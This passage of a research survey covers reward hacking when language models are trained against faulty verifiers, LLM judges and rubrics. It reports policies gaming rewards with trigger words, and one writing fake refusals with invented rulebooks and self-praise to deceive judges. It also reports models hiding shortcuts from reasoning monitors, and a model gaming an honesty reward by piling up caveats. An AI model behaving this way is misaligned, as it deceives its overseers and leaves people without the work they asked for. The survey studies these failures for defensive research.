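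Wu and colleagues point to contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen had evidently seen many of the problems, so training may have helped it recall answers. On a new benchmark that it could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

Chen and colleagues dispute both explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, and they found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. They think the effect of random rewards depends on how strong the model already is.

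Contamination explains why the gains faded on newer problems, but not how random rewards would draw out memorised answers. A full explanation may also need something like the clipping effect. Chen and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with either explanation. The three groups used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

The dispute affects how to interpret the rest of the evidence on noise, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and a Qwen policy that improves under a noisy verifier might also have improved under a random one. Two of the experiments above included a random reward, with J at 0. Rad and colleagues' policy gained only 0.6 points, and Lv and colleagues' policy did not learn when half the questions had flipped rewards. The gains that both groups measured at higher values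 of J therefore depended on the information in the reward.

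## Verifier errors that a model learns to exploit in training

The effects of random false acceptances partly cancel out. But if a verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, every false acceptance rewards the same phrase, and the policy learns to write it. Such an error can be rare when training begins and very common by the end.

### How a rare error spreads

If the phrase, or *trigger*, appears in 1% of a policy's answers, the verifier accepts about 1% of wrong answers, and J is about 0.99. These errors would hardly harm training if they were random.

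But if one of eight wrong answers to a hard question contains the trigger, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.6, the same as for a random false acceptance. The update makes the trigger more common, so it appears in more groups and later updates reinforce it. A trigger that always works gets the same reward as a correct answer, and the model doesn't have to solve the problem to use it. If each update raised the odds of the trigger by 10%, its share would grow from 1% to 9% after 24 updates, 50% after 48 and 99% after 96. The FPR would rise with it, and J would fall almost to 0.

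The policy has to produce text that triggers a verifier error by chance before training can reinforce it. A phrase with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each answer would probably never appear in a run of 128,000 answers. Whether a policy can exploit an error therefore depends on what the policy is likely to write as well as on the verifier.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (May 2026) on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so it served as the gold judge. For training, they added one kind of error to the program at a time. Each run had 500 steps with 256 answers per step, never repeated a question, and used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows accuracy on new sums.

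| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
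| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

In most cases, random errors and systematic false rejections made accuracy rise more slowly, but it ended near the level reached in training without verifier errors. The clearest exception was OLMo trained with half of its correct answers rejected, which was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped.

Even extreme false rejection only delayed learning. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. OLMo added repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models could earn rewards because the verifier still accepted some correct answers. If a verifier rejected every answer on some topic, the policy would learn nothing about that topic.

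Training reached a *plateau* when the verifier accepted near misses or the word "Certainly". With near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from. The gain up to that point was also smaller than it looks, because less random sampling alone raises the untrained Qwen model's accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

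The "python" error caused a *collapse* that destroyed an ability the model started with. Before training, the Qwen model solved 86.2% of the sums at least once in 16 attempts. It solved 90.0% after training with the "Certainly" error, close to the 91.0% after clean training, but only 4.0% after training with the "python" error.

The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But a plateau may not last. With one of the other algorithms, accuracy under the near-miss error levelled off, then began to fall slightly after about step 200.

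### What makes a trigger harmful

The two words had such different effects because the policy answered differently with each. With "Certainly", it started with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote a few lines of code and made up the output, since it had no way to run them. For the sum above, it returned −33.054, but the right answer is 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this association with a trigger's *conditional advantage*:

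C(t) = average of A\*(y) over all answers y that contain the trigger t

Here A\* is the GRPO advantage that an answer would get from the gold judge. Suppose a policy answers a question four times and two answers are right, so A\* is +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If the trigger appears in both right answers and one wrong one, C is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or +0.33. If it appears in one right answer and both wrong ones, C is −0.33.

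Their second predictor is how often the trigger appears before training. To test both predictors, they collected three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's answers. They then trained about 60 policies, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing one of the phrases. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
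|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. One of these, "Reason step by", comes from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeatedly copying the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and it disappeared during training. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau even when they were fairly rare, because training on correct answers also made them more common.

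The rare, negative triggers may have failed to spread because the policy learned the task first. A trigger earns extra reward only while the policy's other answers are often wrong, so it adds little once the policy has learned the task.

A trigger's reliability also affects whether a policy learns to exploit it. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, neither policy collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither policy exploited the error. A policy that gets 86% of sums right earns more reward than one that relies on a trigger that works 80% of the time, but no policy can earn more than one whose trigger always works.

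The same trigger can also be harmless for one policy and disastrous for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. With the "Certainly" error, however, it plateaued much lower than the base models did.

Both predictors require the developer to know the trigger and have a gold judge, so they are more useful for explaining a failure than for preventing one. The evidence for them also comes from a single arithmetic task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims for a more general account, with a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

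### A lower error rate that did more harm

In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, which halved the range it accepted. If the right answer is 100 and the tolerance is 10%, the original verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, and the new one accepts only 100 to 110. The new verifier accepts fewer wrong answers at the start of training, so its FPR is lower and its J is higher. Yet it produced worse policies, especially with OLMo.

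They suggest that the one-sided range pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. With the original range, a policy that makes small errors does best by aiming for 100, the correct answer, because it is in the middle of the range. With the one-sided range, half of the near misses around 100 fall outside, so aiming for 105 is safer. The false positive rate rose to almost 100% with either verifier, so the initial rates were poor predictors of the later ones.

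### Policies that fooled real verifiers

LLM judges sometimes approve answers with no content. Gupta and Joshi summarise tests by Zhao and colleagues in which Llama-3-70B approved such answers 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o approved them 14.6% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became the same stock opening with no solution after it.

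Whether a policy finds such a weakness can depend on chance. Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy on MATH ten times against the same judge, changing only the random seed. Five runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied a similar failure in mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. A rule checker graded each answer from a 7-billion-parameter policy, and a model rechecked the answers the rules had rejected. A small reasoning model worked well for this second check. The researchers then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. On a fixed test set, the share of wrongly rejected answers it recovered rose from 49% to 62%, and its acceptances became more reliable.

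After about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply, but true accuracy was falling, according to GPT-4o's grades of answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The policy had started to write single characters or long stretches of meaningless text. The same failure occurred with two other training sets.

| Training data (test) | Rules alone | Rules and a verifier the policy did not hack | Rules and the hacked verifier |
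|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (six mathematics benchmarks) | 55.0% | 57.3% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 (the same six) | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (GPQA Diamond) | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% |

These are the best results from each run, so they understate the harm from continuing to train after the hacking began. Even so, the policy trained on WebInstruct-Verified with the hacked verifier scored slightly below its starting score of 36.4%.

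Huang and colleagues repeated the DeepscaleR experiment with xVerify-3B, a *discriminative* verifier, which gives its verdict without written reasoning. The average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% to 20.4% in the other DeepscaleR runs. In separate tests, six representative kinds of deceptive answers fooled the fine-tuned generative verifier 11% to 35% of the time and xVerify-3B at most 1.1% of the time.

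Huang and colleagues think that misleading text can steer a verifier's written reasoning, and that training on verdicts alone teaches a model to ignore surface features. If so, the written checks that make generative verifiers more accurate in best-of-N also make them easier to fool. But the two verifiers they compared also had different training data, which could explain some of the difference. Another fine-tuned generative verifier did badly on the deceptive answers, yet the policies trained with it showed no sign of hacking. The small reasoning model was also easy to deceive before fine-tuning, but the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the vulnerability, and that a stronger one might find it.

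Process reward models have similar problems when they supply the reward. When Agrawal, Liu and Huang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with such a reward, its GSM8K score fell from 71.1% to 31.2%, according to Gupta and Joshi. Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the answers of another policy trained against a process reward model, and 43% of its gain in reward disappeared. Much of what the policy had learned was evidently wording that the reward model scored highly.

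Agrawal, Liu and Huang avoided reward hacking by using a process reward model only when the final-answer check rejected every answer in a group. The reward model can then rank failed attempts but cannot place a wrong answer above a correct one.

Programs that check answers exactly can still test for the wrong thing. In a logic task by Helff and colleagues, policies had to find a rule that explained some labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the rule gave the correct labels. The policies learned to list the labels one by one, and from about step 250 their reward rose while they got no better at finding rules. A checker that also tested the rule on a logically equivalent version of the problem prevented this.

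According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), Anthropic noticed in February 2026 that its model Mythos Preview was exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model had learned to raise its score by piling up warnings and caveats. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the training environment. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month to review them, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

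According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), Anthropic also deliberately trained a model in environments that allowed cheating. The model cheated on many other graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests without grading. It took part in harmful tasks only when the prompt announced grading and a grader was clearly visible.

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates from a 25-scenario benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while several models from other companies had rates above 10%.

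### Training a judge on its own failures

Once developers know which answers fool a judge, they can train the judge to reject them. Li, Wu and Liu searched for such answers automatically and fine-tuned their judge on them. Over ten runs, the mean number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few runs with very high counts had raised the original mean. Across two datasets, the fine-tuned judge also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused with the original judge.

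The repair covers only the failures that the first search found. A second search found new triggers that fooled the repaired judges between 9% and 31% of the time. The training results also come from a single pairing of policy and judge, and a longer run or a stronger policy could find new triggers too.

### Reward models that search for their own errors

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a reward model's own scores to find its mistakes. Their method, REFORM, works as follows:

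1. A policy trained to write good answers proposes several likely next tokens.
2. The method picks the token that leads to a low reward while keeping the text fluent, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The result should be a good answer with a bad score.
3. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, writes bad answers in the same way, with the method picking tokens that lead to a high reward.
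4. The method keeps the answers that the reward model ranks on the wrong side of the original pair, adds them to the data with the right label, and trains a new reward model.

Applying this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently added about 10% more pairs. The new reward models lost less accuracy, on average, when answers contained padding, repetition or misspellings, though they did slightly worse with changes in capitalisation. On ordinary pairs, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. With 512 test pairs in each, differences this small could be due to chance.

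The method may be less useful against hacking than these results suggest. It was better than simpler methods at finding good answers with low scores, but only about as good at finding bad answers with high scores, which are the ones a policy exploits. Pathmanathan and Huang tested it on preferences about helpfulness and harm, not on tasks with checkable answers, and they do not expect it to find every failure.

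### Occasional access to a trusted verifier

A developer may have an accurate verifier that is impractical to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues tried alternating between such a verifier, which served as the gold judge, and the faulty one. Using the gold judge once every 10 steps turned a plateau into something closer to a delay. With the "python" trigger, that frequency only slowed the policy's collapse, and preventing the collapse took the gold judge every second step.

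In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every response and gave no training signal, so all further learning came from the steps with the gold judge. A developer could have skipped the other steps from then on without losing anything. Where a collapse is possible, a cheap verifier may save little, because half of the steps need the more expensive gold judge anyway.

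### Monitoring with a second evaluator

A second evaluator that plays no part in the reward can reveal hacking. If the training reward rises while the second evaluator's score stays flat or falls, the model may be exploiting the verifier. Huang and colleagues detected hacking this way with GPT-4o, after they had checked its verdicts against those of two people on 1,000 ordinary answers and found close agreement. But an evaluator that is reliable on ordinary answers may still miss the strange ones that appear after hacking begins, and GPT-4o itself accepts some empty answers.

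When monitoring produces a warning, the developer still has to notice it, return to an earlier checkpoint and fix the verifier. Xataka reports that some human reviewers at Anthropic dismissed alerts about real problems as false alarms.

A reasoning model often mentions a shortcut in its written reasoning before taking it, so a monitor that reads this reasoning can also catch exploits. Penalising such mentions in training makes the monitor part of the reward, and the policy can then learn to avoid detection.

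Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common.

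This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. However, a comparable run suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions of shortcuts. In that run, the evaluator could not see the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

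## Training on open-ended tasks with LLM judges

A program can check a sum against an answer key, but no such key can be written for an essay, medical advice or a chat. Two good essays on the same subject may not share a sentence, and accurate advice can still leave out what the patient most needed to hear. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that proofs and partial credit also lack an exact checker. Developers who train policies on such tasks have to take the reward from a reward model or an LLM judge. A policy can exploit a judge just as it can exploit a faulty answer checker, and the developer is less likely to notice without a key.

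### From a judge's opinion to a reward

A *pointwise* judge reads one answer and gives it a score, such as a whole number from 0 to 9, which becomes the reward. This takes one call per answer. But whole-number scores often tie, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers whose rewards are all equal.

A *pairwise* judge picks the better of two answers. Each answer's reward can then be the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. For example, an answer that beats two of three others earns 0.67. Comparing every pair in a group of G answers takes G(G − 1)/2 calls, or twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The average reward in a group is always 0.5, however good the answers are, so the training reward cannot show whether the policy is improving.

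A judge can also rank a whole group in one call, an option in *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents that use tools. With a rubric, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge finds it met and 0 if not. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric gives 5 points for saying when to seek urgent care, 3 for asking the baby's age and 2 for using clear language. An answer that does everything except ask the age earns 7/10, or 0.7.

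| Method | Reward for an answer | Calls for 8 answers | Calls for 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Its score | 8 | 16 |
| Pairwise, one order | Share of the others it beats | 28 | 120 |
| Pairwise, both orders | Share of the others it beats | 56 | 240 |
| Ranking the group | Its rank | 1 | 1 |
| Rubric, all criteria in one call | Weighted share of criteria met | 8 | 16 |

A judge that reasons also uses more compute per call, because it writes a long text each time. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. Moving from pointwise to pairwise judging made training take about six times as long on the same hardware. *AgentTune* advises against calling a hosted judge for every answer during training, because this adds a long delay and improves the signal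 only slightly. It offers a compact classifier for scoring answers during training and keeps the judge mainly for evaluation.

### Judges with and without reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested whether judges that reason before scoring produce better policies. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, using an LLM as the gold judge.

1. The gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers to general requests from 0 to 9.
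2. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict the scores. The non-reasoning judges learned only the scores. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning as well, which is called *distillation*, and then trained with GRPO.
3. Three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all already able to follow instructions) trained against one judge at a time for up to 1,200 steps.
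4. The gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new requests.

In step 2, GRPO rewarded a judge for predicting a score close to the gold judge's:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

The penalty is small for a one-point error and reaches its maximum at nine points. This stage helped mostly by reducing the share of malformed judgments from 5–10% to less than 1%.

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from those judges. The gold judge's scores rose and then fell, and by the end all these policies showed severe reward hacking. With a larger training judge, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge, but none prevented the hacking.

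With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores rose throughout training, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the Llama policy had learned to deceive the gold judge.

### Answers that deceived the gold judge

In one case, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on the habits that a person should change to become successful. The policy refused, saying that a platform rule forbade writing essays. It then added a line suggesting that its response had ended, a note praising the refusal as correct, an invented rulebook that banned exactly what the user had asked for, and more praise. In its written reasoning, the gold judge treated the rulebook as real and found no sign of manipulation. It gave the answer a 9.

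The policy used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 answers that Liu and colleagues inspected. Their instructions to the judge already warned about answers written to win a high score. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the experiment. GPT-4.1 is the judge in Arena-Hard-V2, a chat benchmark, where it compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing. Of the 28 other models, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher (92.4%), and DeepSeek-R1 was just behind the policy (89.2%). The Llama policy scored much lower, 39.1%, on the benchmark's hard prompts, many of which are about software and mathematics. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did not reach the same level.

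A second Llama policy, trained against a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two parts. Its answers contained false end-of-text markers and repeated self-praise. They also restated the user's request with extra requirements that the answer happened to meet. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own, and marked down the competing answer for not meeting them.

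A developer who used GPT-4.1 as a second evaluator to watch for hacking might therefore have seen nothing wrong. Requiring two judges to agree does not remove a bias they share either. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes training a policy to write less like a machine. Two judges saw each pair of texts in both orders, and any disagreement counted as a tie. The trained policy won 83% of blind comparisons, but it also learned the judges' length preference, and the length of its texts collapsed. Adding supervised examples to the training corrected this.

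### What made the reasoning judges different

Liu and colleagues varied how the judges learned and how much they reasoned. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| The same, given rubrics | 89.7 | Low by the end |
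| 4 billion, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Low by the end |
| 8 billion, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Low by the end |
| 8 billion, distilled, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | More hacking than with 200 tokens |
| 8 billion, distilled, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below 980 tokens on average |
| 4 billion, distilled, long reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8 billion, distilled, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Very high |

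For the second row, the gold judge wrote a rubric for each request. These rubrics raised the judge's agreement above that of the best reasoning judge, but the policies still ended with low gold scores. The two judges with 4 billion parameters differed by less than one point in agreement, yet their policies had opposite outcomes. Agreement on ordinary answers evidently did not capture the difference between these judges.

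Shared weaknesses may be the missing factor. A judge trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning probably makes similar mistakes, so answers that exploit those mistakes have a good chance of also scoring well with the gold judge. A judge trained without that reasoning has different weaknesses, and the gold judge can mark down answers that exploit them. If so, some of distillation's apparent advantage comes from exploits that also work on the gold judge. Liu and colleagues instead conclude that access to a strong judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective judge. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the gold judge supplied both the reasoning to imitate and the final grades.

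There is still good evidence that a stronger judge helps for a while. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the decline, and longer reasoning reduced hacking. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, still declined, but they peaked higher and fell less than those trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured judges of interactive web pages against human ratings instead of a gold model. A weaker judge led to weaker policies, and training became fairly stable once the judge's correlation with human ratings passed 0.8.

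The experiment shows that a high score from a strong judge does not prove quality. By the end of training, the gold judge was scoring refusals as excellent essays. For any policy whose answers nobody had read, the judge's scores from the last few hundred steps are therefore weak evidence of whether the answers had improved.

### Rubrics as rewards

Without a rubric, a judge that gives one overall score must choose its own criteria. A rubric sets the criteria in advance, and a developer can read and correct them. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the rubric from the question and a reference answer, using four kinds of criteria. Essential criteria cover facts or safety checks without which the answer fails, important criteria cover reasoning and completeness, optional criteria cover style and extra depth, and pitfalls cover common mistakes.

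Early results were encouraging. Scale AI (2025), the company behind much of this work, says that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with rubrics outscored the much larger GPT-4.1 on a test of legal analysis. The comparison favours the small model because it had trained for the task. *Chasing the Tail* reports that rubric rewards substantially reduced over-optimisation when the rubrics were designed to distinguish excellent answers from good ones.

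*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, distinguishes two ways such training fails. In a *verdict error*, the judge marks a criterion as met when the answer does not meet it, which a better judge can fix. A better judge cannot fix a *rubric error*, because the judge already applies every criterion correctly but the criteria reward the wrong things.

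### Wrong verdicts

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of three frontier models from different companies checked the judge's verdicts. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept and measured the share that all three models rejected.

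With the weak judge, the share of the policy's new gains that were mistakes by the judge rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

On the policy's answers before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about twice as many medical criteria as gpt-oss-120b and nearly four times as many scientific ones. During training, it wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as gpt-oss-120b. These results suggest that training widened the gap between the judges, although the two counts used slightly different rules for what the panel had to reject.

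HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, provides a separate check on the medical policies. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrong acceptances into three types:

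- In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, a criterion might ask for a dose and the interval between doses, and the answer gives only the dose.
- In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, such as a warning that a reader could infer.
- In 29%, the answer was only loosely related to what the criterion asked for, such as naming the right disease but the wrong test for it.

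The strong judge made fewer mistakes, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The panel members may share some of these weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Mahmoud and colleagues counted an acceptance as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so shared leniency would make the true error rates higher than the reported ones.

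Checking verdicts with three frontier models is expensive, so the same study proposes a warning sign that needs no other judge. The policy writes some answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training.

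Researchers can also study verdict errors by giving the judge known biases, so they know in advance which exploits to look for. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed for doing this and a tool that searches the policy's answers for signs of hacking.

### Wrong rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues next compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the same model before training. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them. Both comparisons used the same answers and judges, so the difference came from the rubrics.

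On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. LLM judges often favour long answers, which would have helped the trained policy, so length bias cannot easily explain why it lost. But no people took part in this comparison, and each setup had only one training run.

The weighting of the rubrics may be a cause. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require a statement to be true or something to be absent carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to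 49.6%. The answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations. They did not test the explanation directly by training on rubrics that put more weight on mistakes.

With the strong judge, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.3 in medicine, and by 0.3 instead of 1.65 in science. Even so, judges without the rubric preferred the trained science policy on only 37.6% of prompts. The warning sign based on the policy's own probabilities did not reveal the problem either. It kept improving until the end of the runs with the strong judge, presumably because it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, even if the rubric is flawed.

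A model can exploit a single badly designed criterion. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a reward for the share of an answer's legal citations that refer to real statutes. An answer with three real citations and one invented one earns 0.75. Citing each real statute four times raises the reward to 0.92, because 12 of the 13 citations are then real. Training on this reward raised it from 0.542 to 0.934, while the score on the legal task went from 0.667 to 0.669. Repetition raises the reward even if every citation is checked correctly, so a more accurate checker would not have helped. A training method that balanced this reward against others reduced the repetition and raised the task score to 0.681.

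Systems that look up information can take a similar shortcut, because a judge of their answers is likely to reward thorough searching and citations. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) describes a search agent that earned separate points during training for searching, for citing sources that appeared to support its answers and for following the required format. The agent learned to collect these points without finding the right answer. Its reward held at about 0.50 while the share of questions it answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum length of its answers did not stop the decline. Awarding the extra points only when the answer is right would remove the shortcut, but that requires questions with a known answer, which open-ended tasks don't have.

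### Rubric dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the policy for meeting the same criteria throughout training. Many rubrics also share generic criteria such as "well organised", so a policy can earn those points on almost any prompt by opening every answer with a neat summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varies the criteria by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step.

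Within a step, the judge grades all the answers to a prompt against the same reduced rubric, which keeps their rewards comparable. It still grades every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judge calls. *AgentTune* varies the wording of the judge's instructions from call to call for a similar reason.

Suppose two answers each score one point above their group's average. The first gains the whole point on one criterion, and the second gains a tenth of a point on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out at each step, both answers keep half a point on average. But the first answer's lead is either 1 or 0 at any step, while the second's usually stays between 0.3 and 0.7. Tricks that satisfy a single criterion therefore produce a noisier signal, so the policy should learn them more slowly. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established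 result.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on benchmarks not used in training. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the gold judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Share of criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
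|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Without dropout, the medical policy's gold score peaked at around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science, late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit. With dropout, answers stayed more varied, and scores improved most on criteria that can only be met with content, such as comparing findings or considering a patient's circumstances.

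Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science, the gold score fell 16 to 18 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. The peak scores were close, so stopping at the right time mattered more than dropout. The policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the best average late in training with dropout. Finding that peak requires regular checks with a gold judge, so dropout is more useful to developers who cannot run them.

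Leaving out 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly worse results late in training than leaving out none, probably because the remaining criteria didn't cover everything that matters. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers also did worse than the plain rubric, at 27.0%, possibly because it concentrated training on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

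Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some of them are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which further improved the gold scores for every model size in both subjects. But their gold judge also used rubrics, so these scores would not reveal a fault that no criterion covers.

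## Whether a judge's accuracy predicts better models

For *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues trained 17 policies against different reward models, and each run took two days on 16 GPUs. Scoring one 8-billion-parameter reward model on their benchmark takes about eight minutes. Developers therefore tend to pick a judge by its benchmark accuracy and hope it will give the best results in use. Accuracy predicts best-of-N results fairly well, but it is a much weaker guide to training results.

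### What the benchmarks measure

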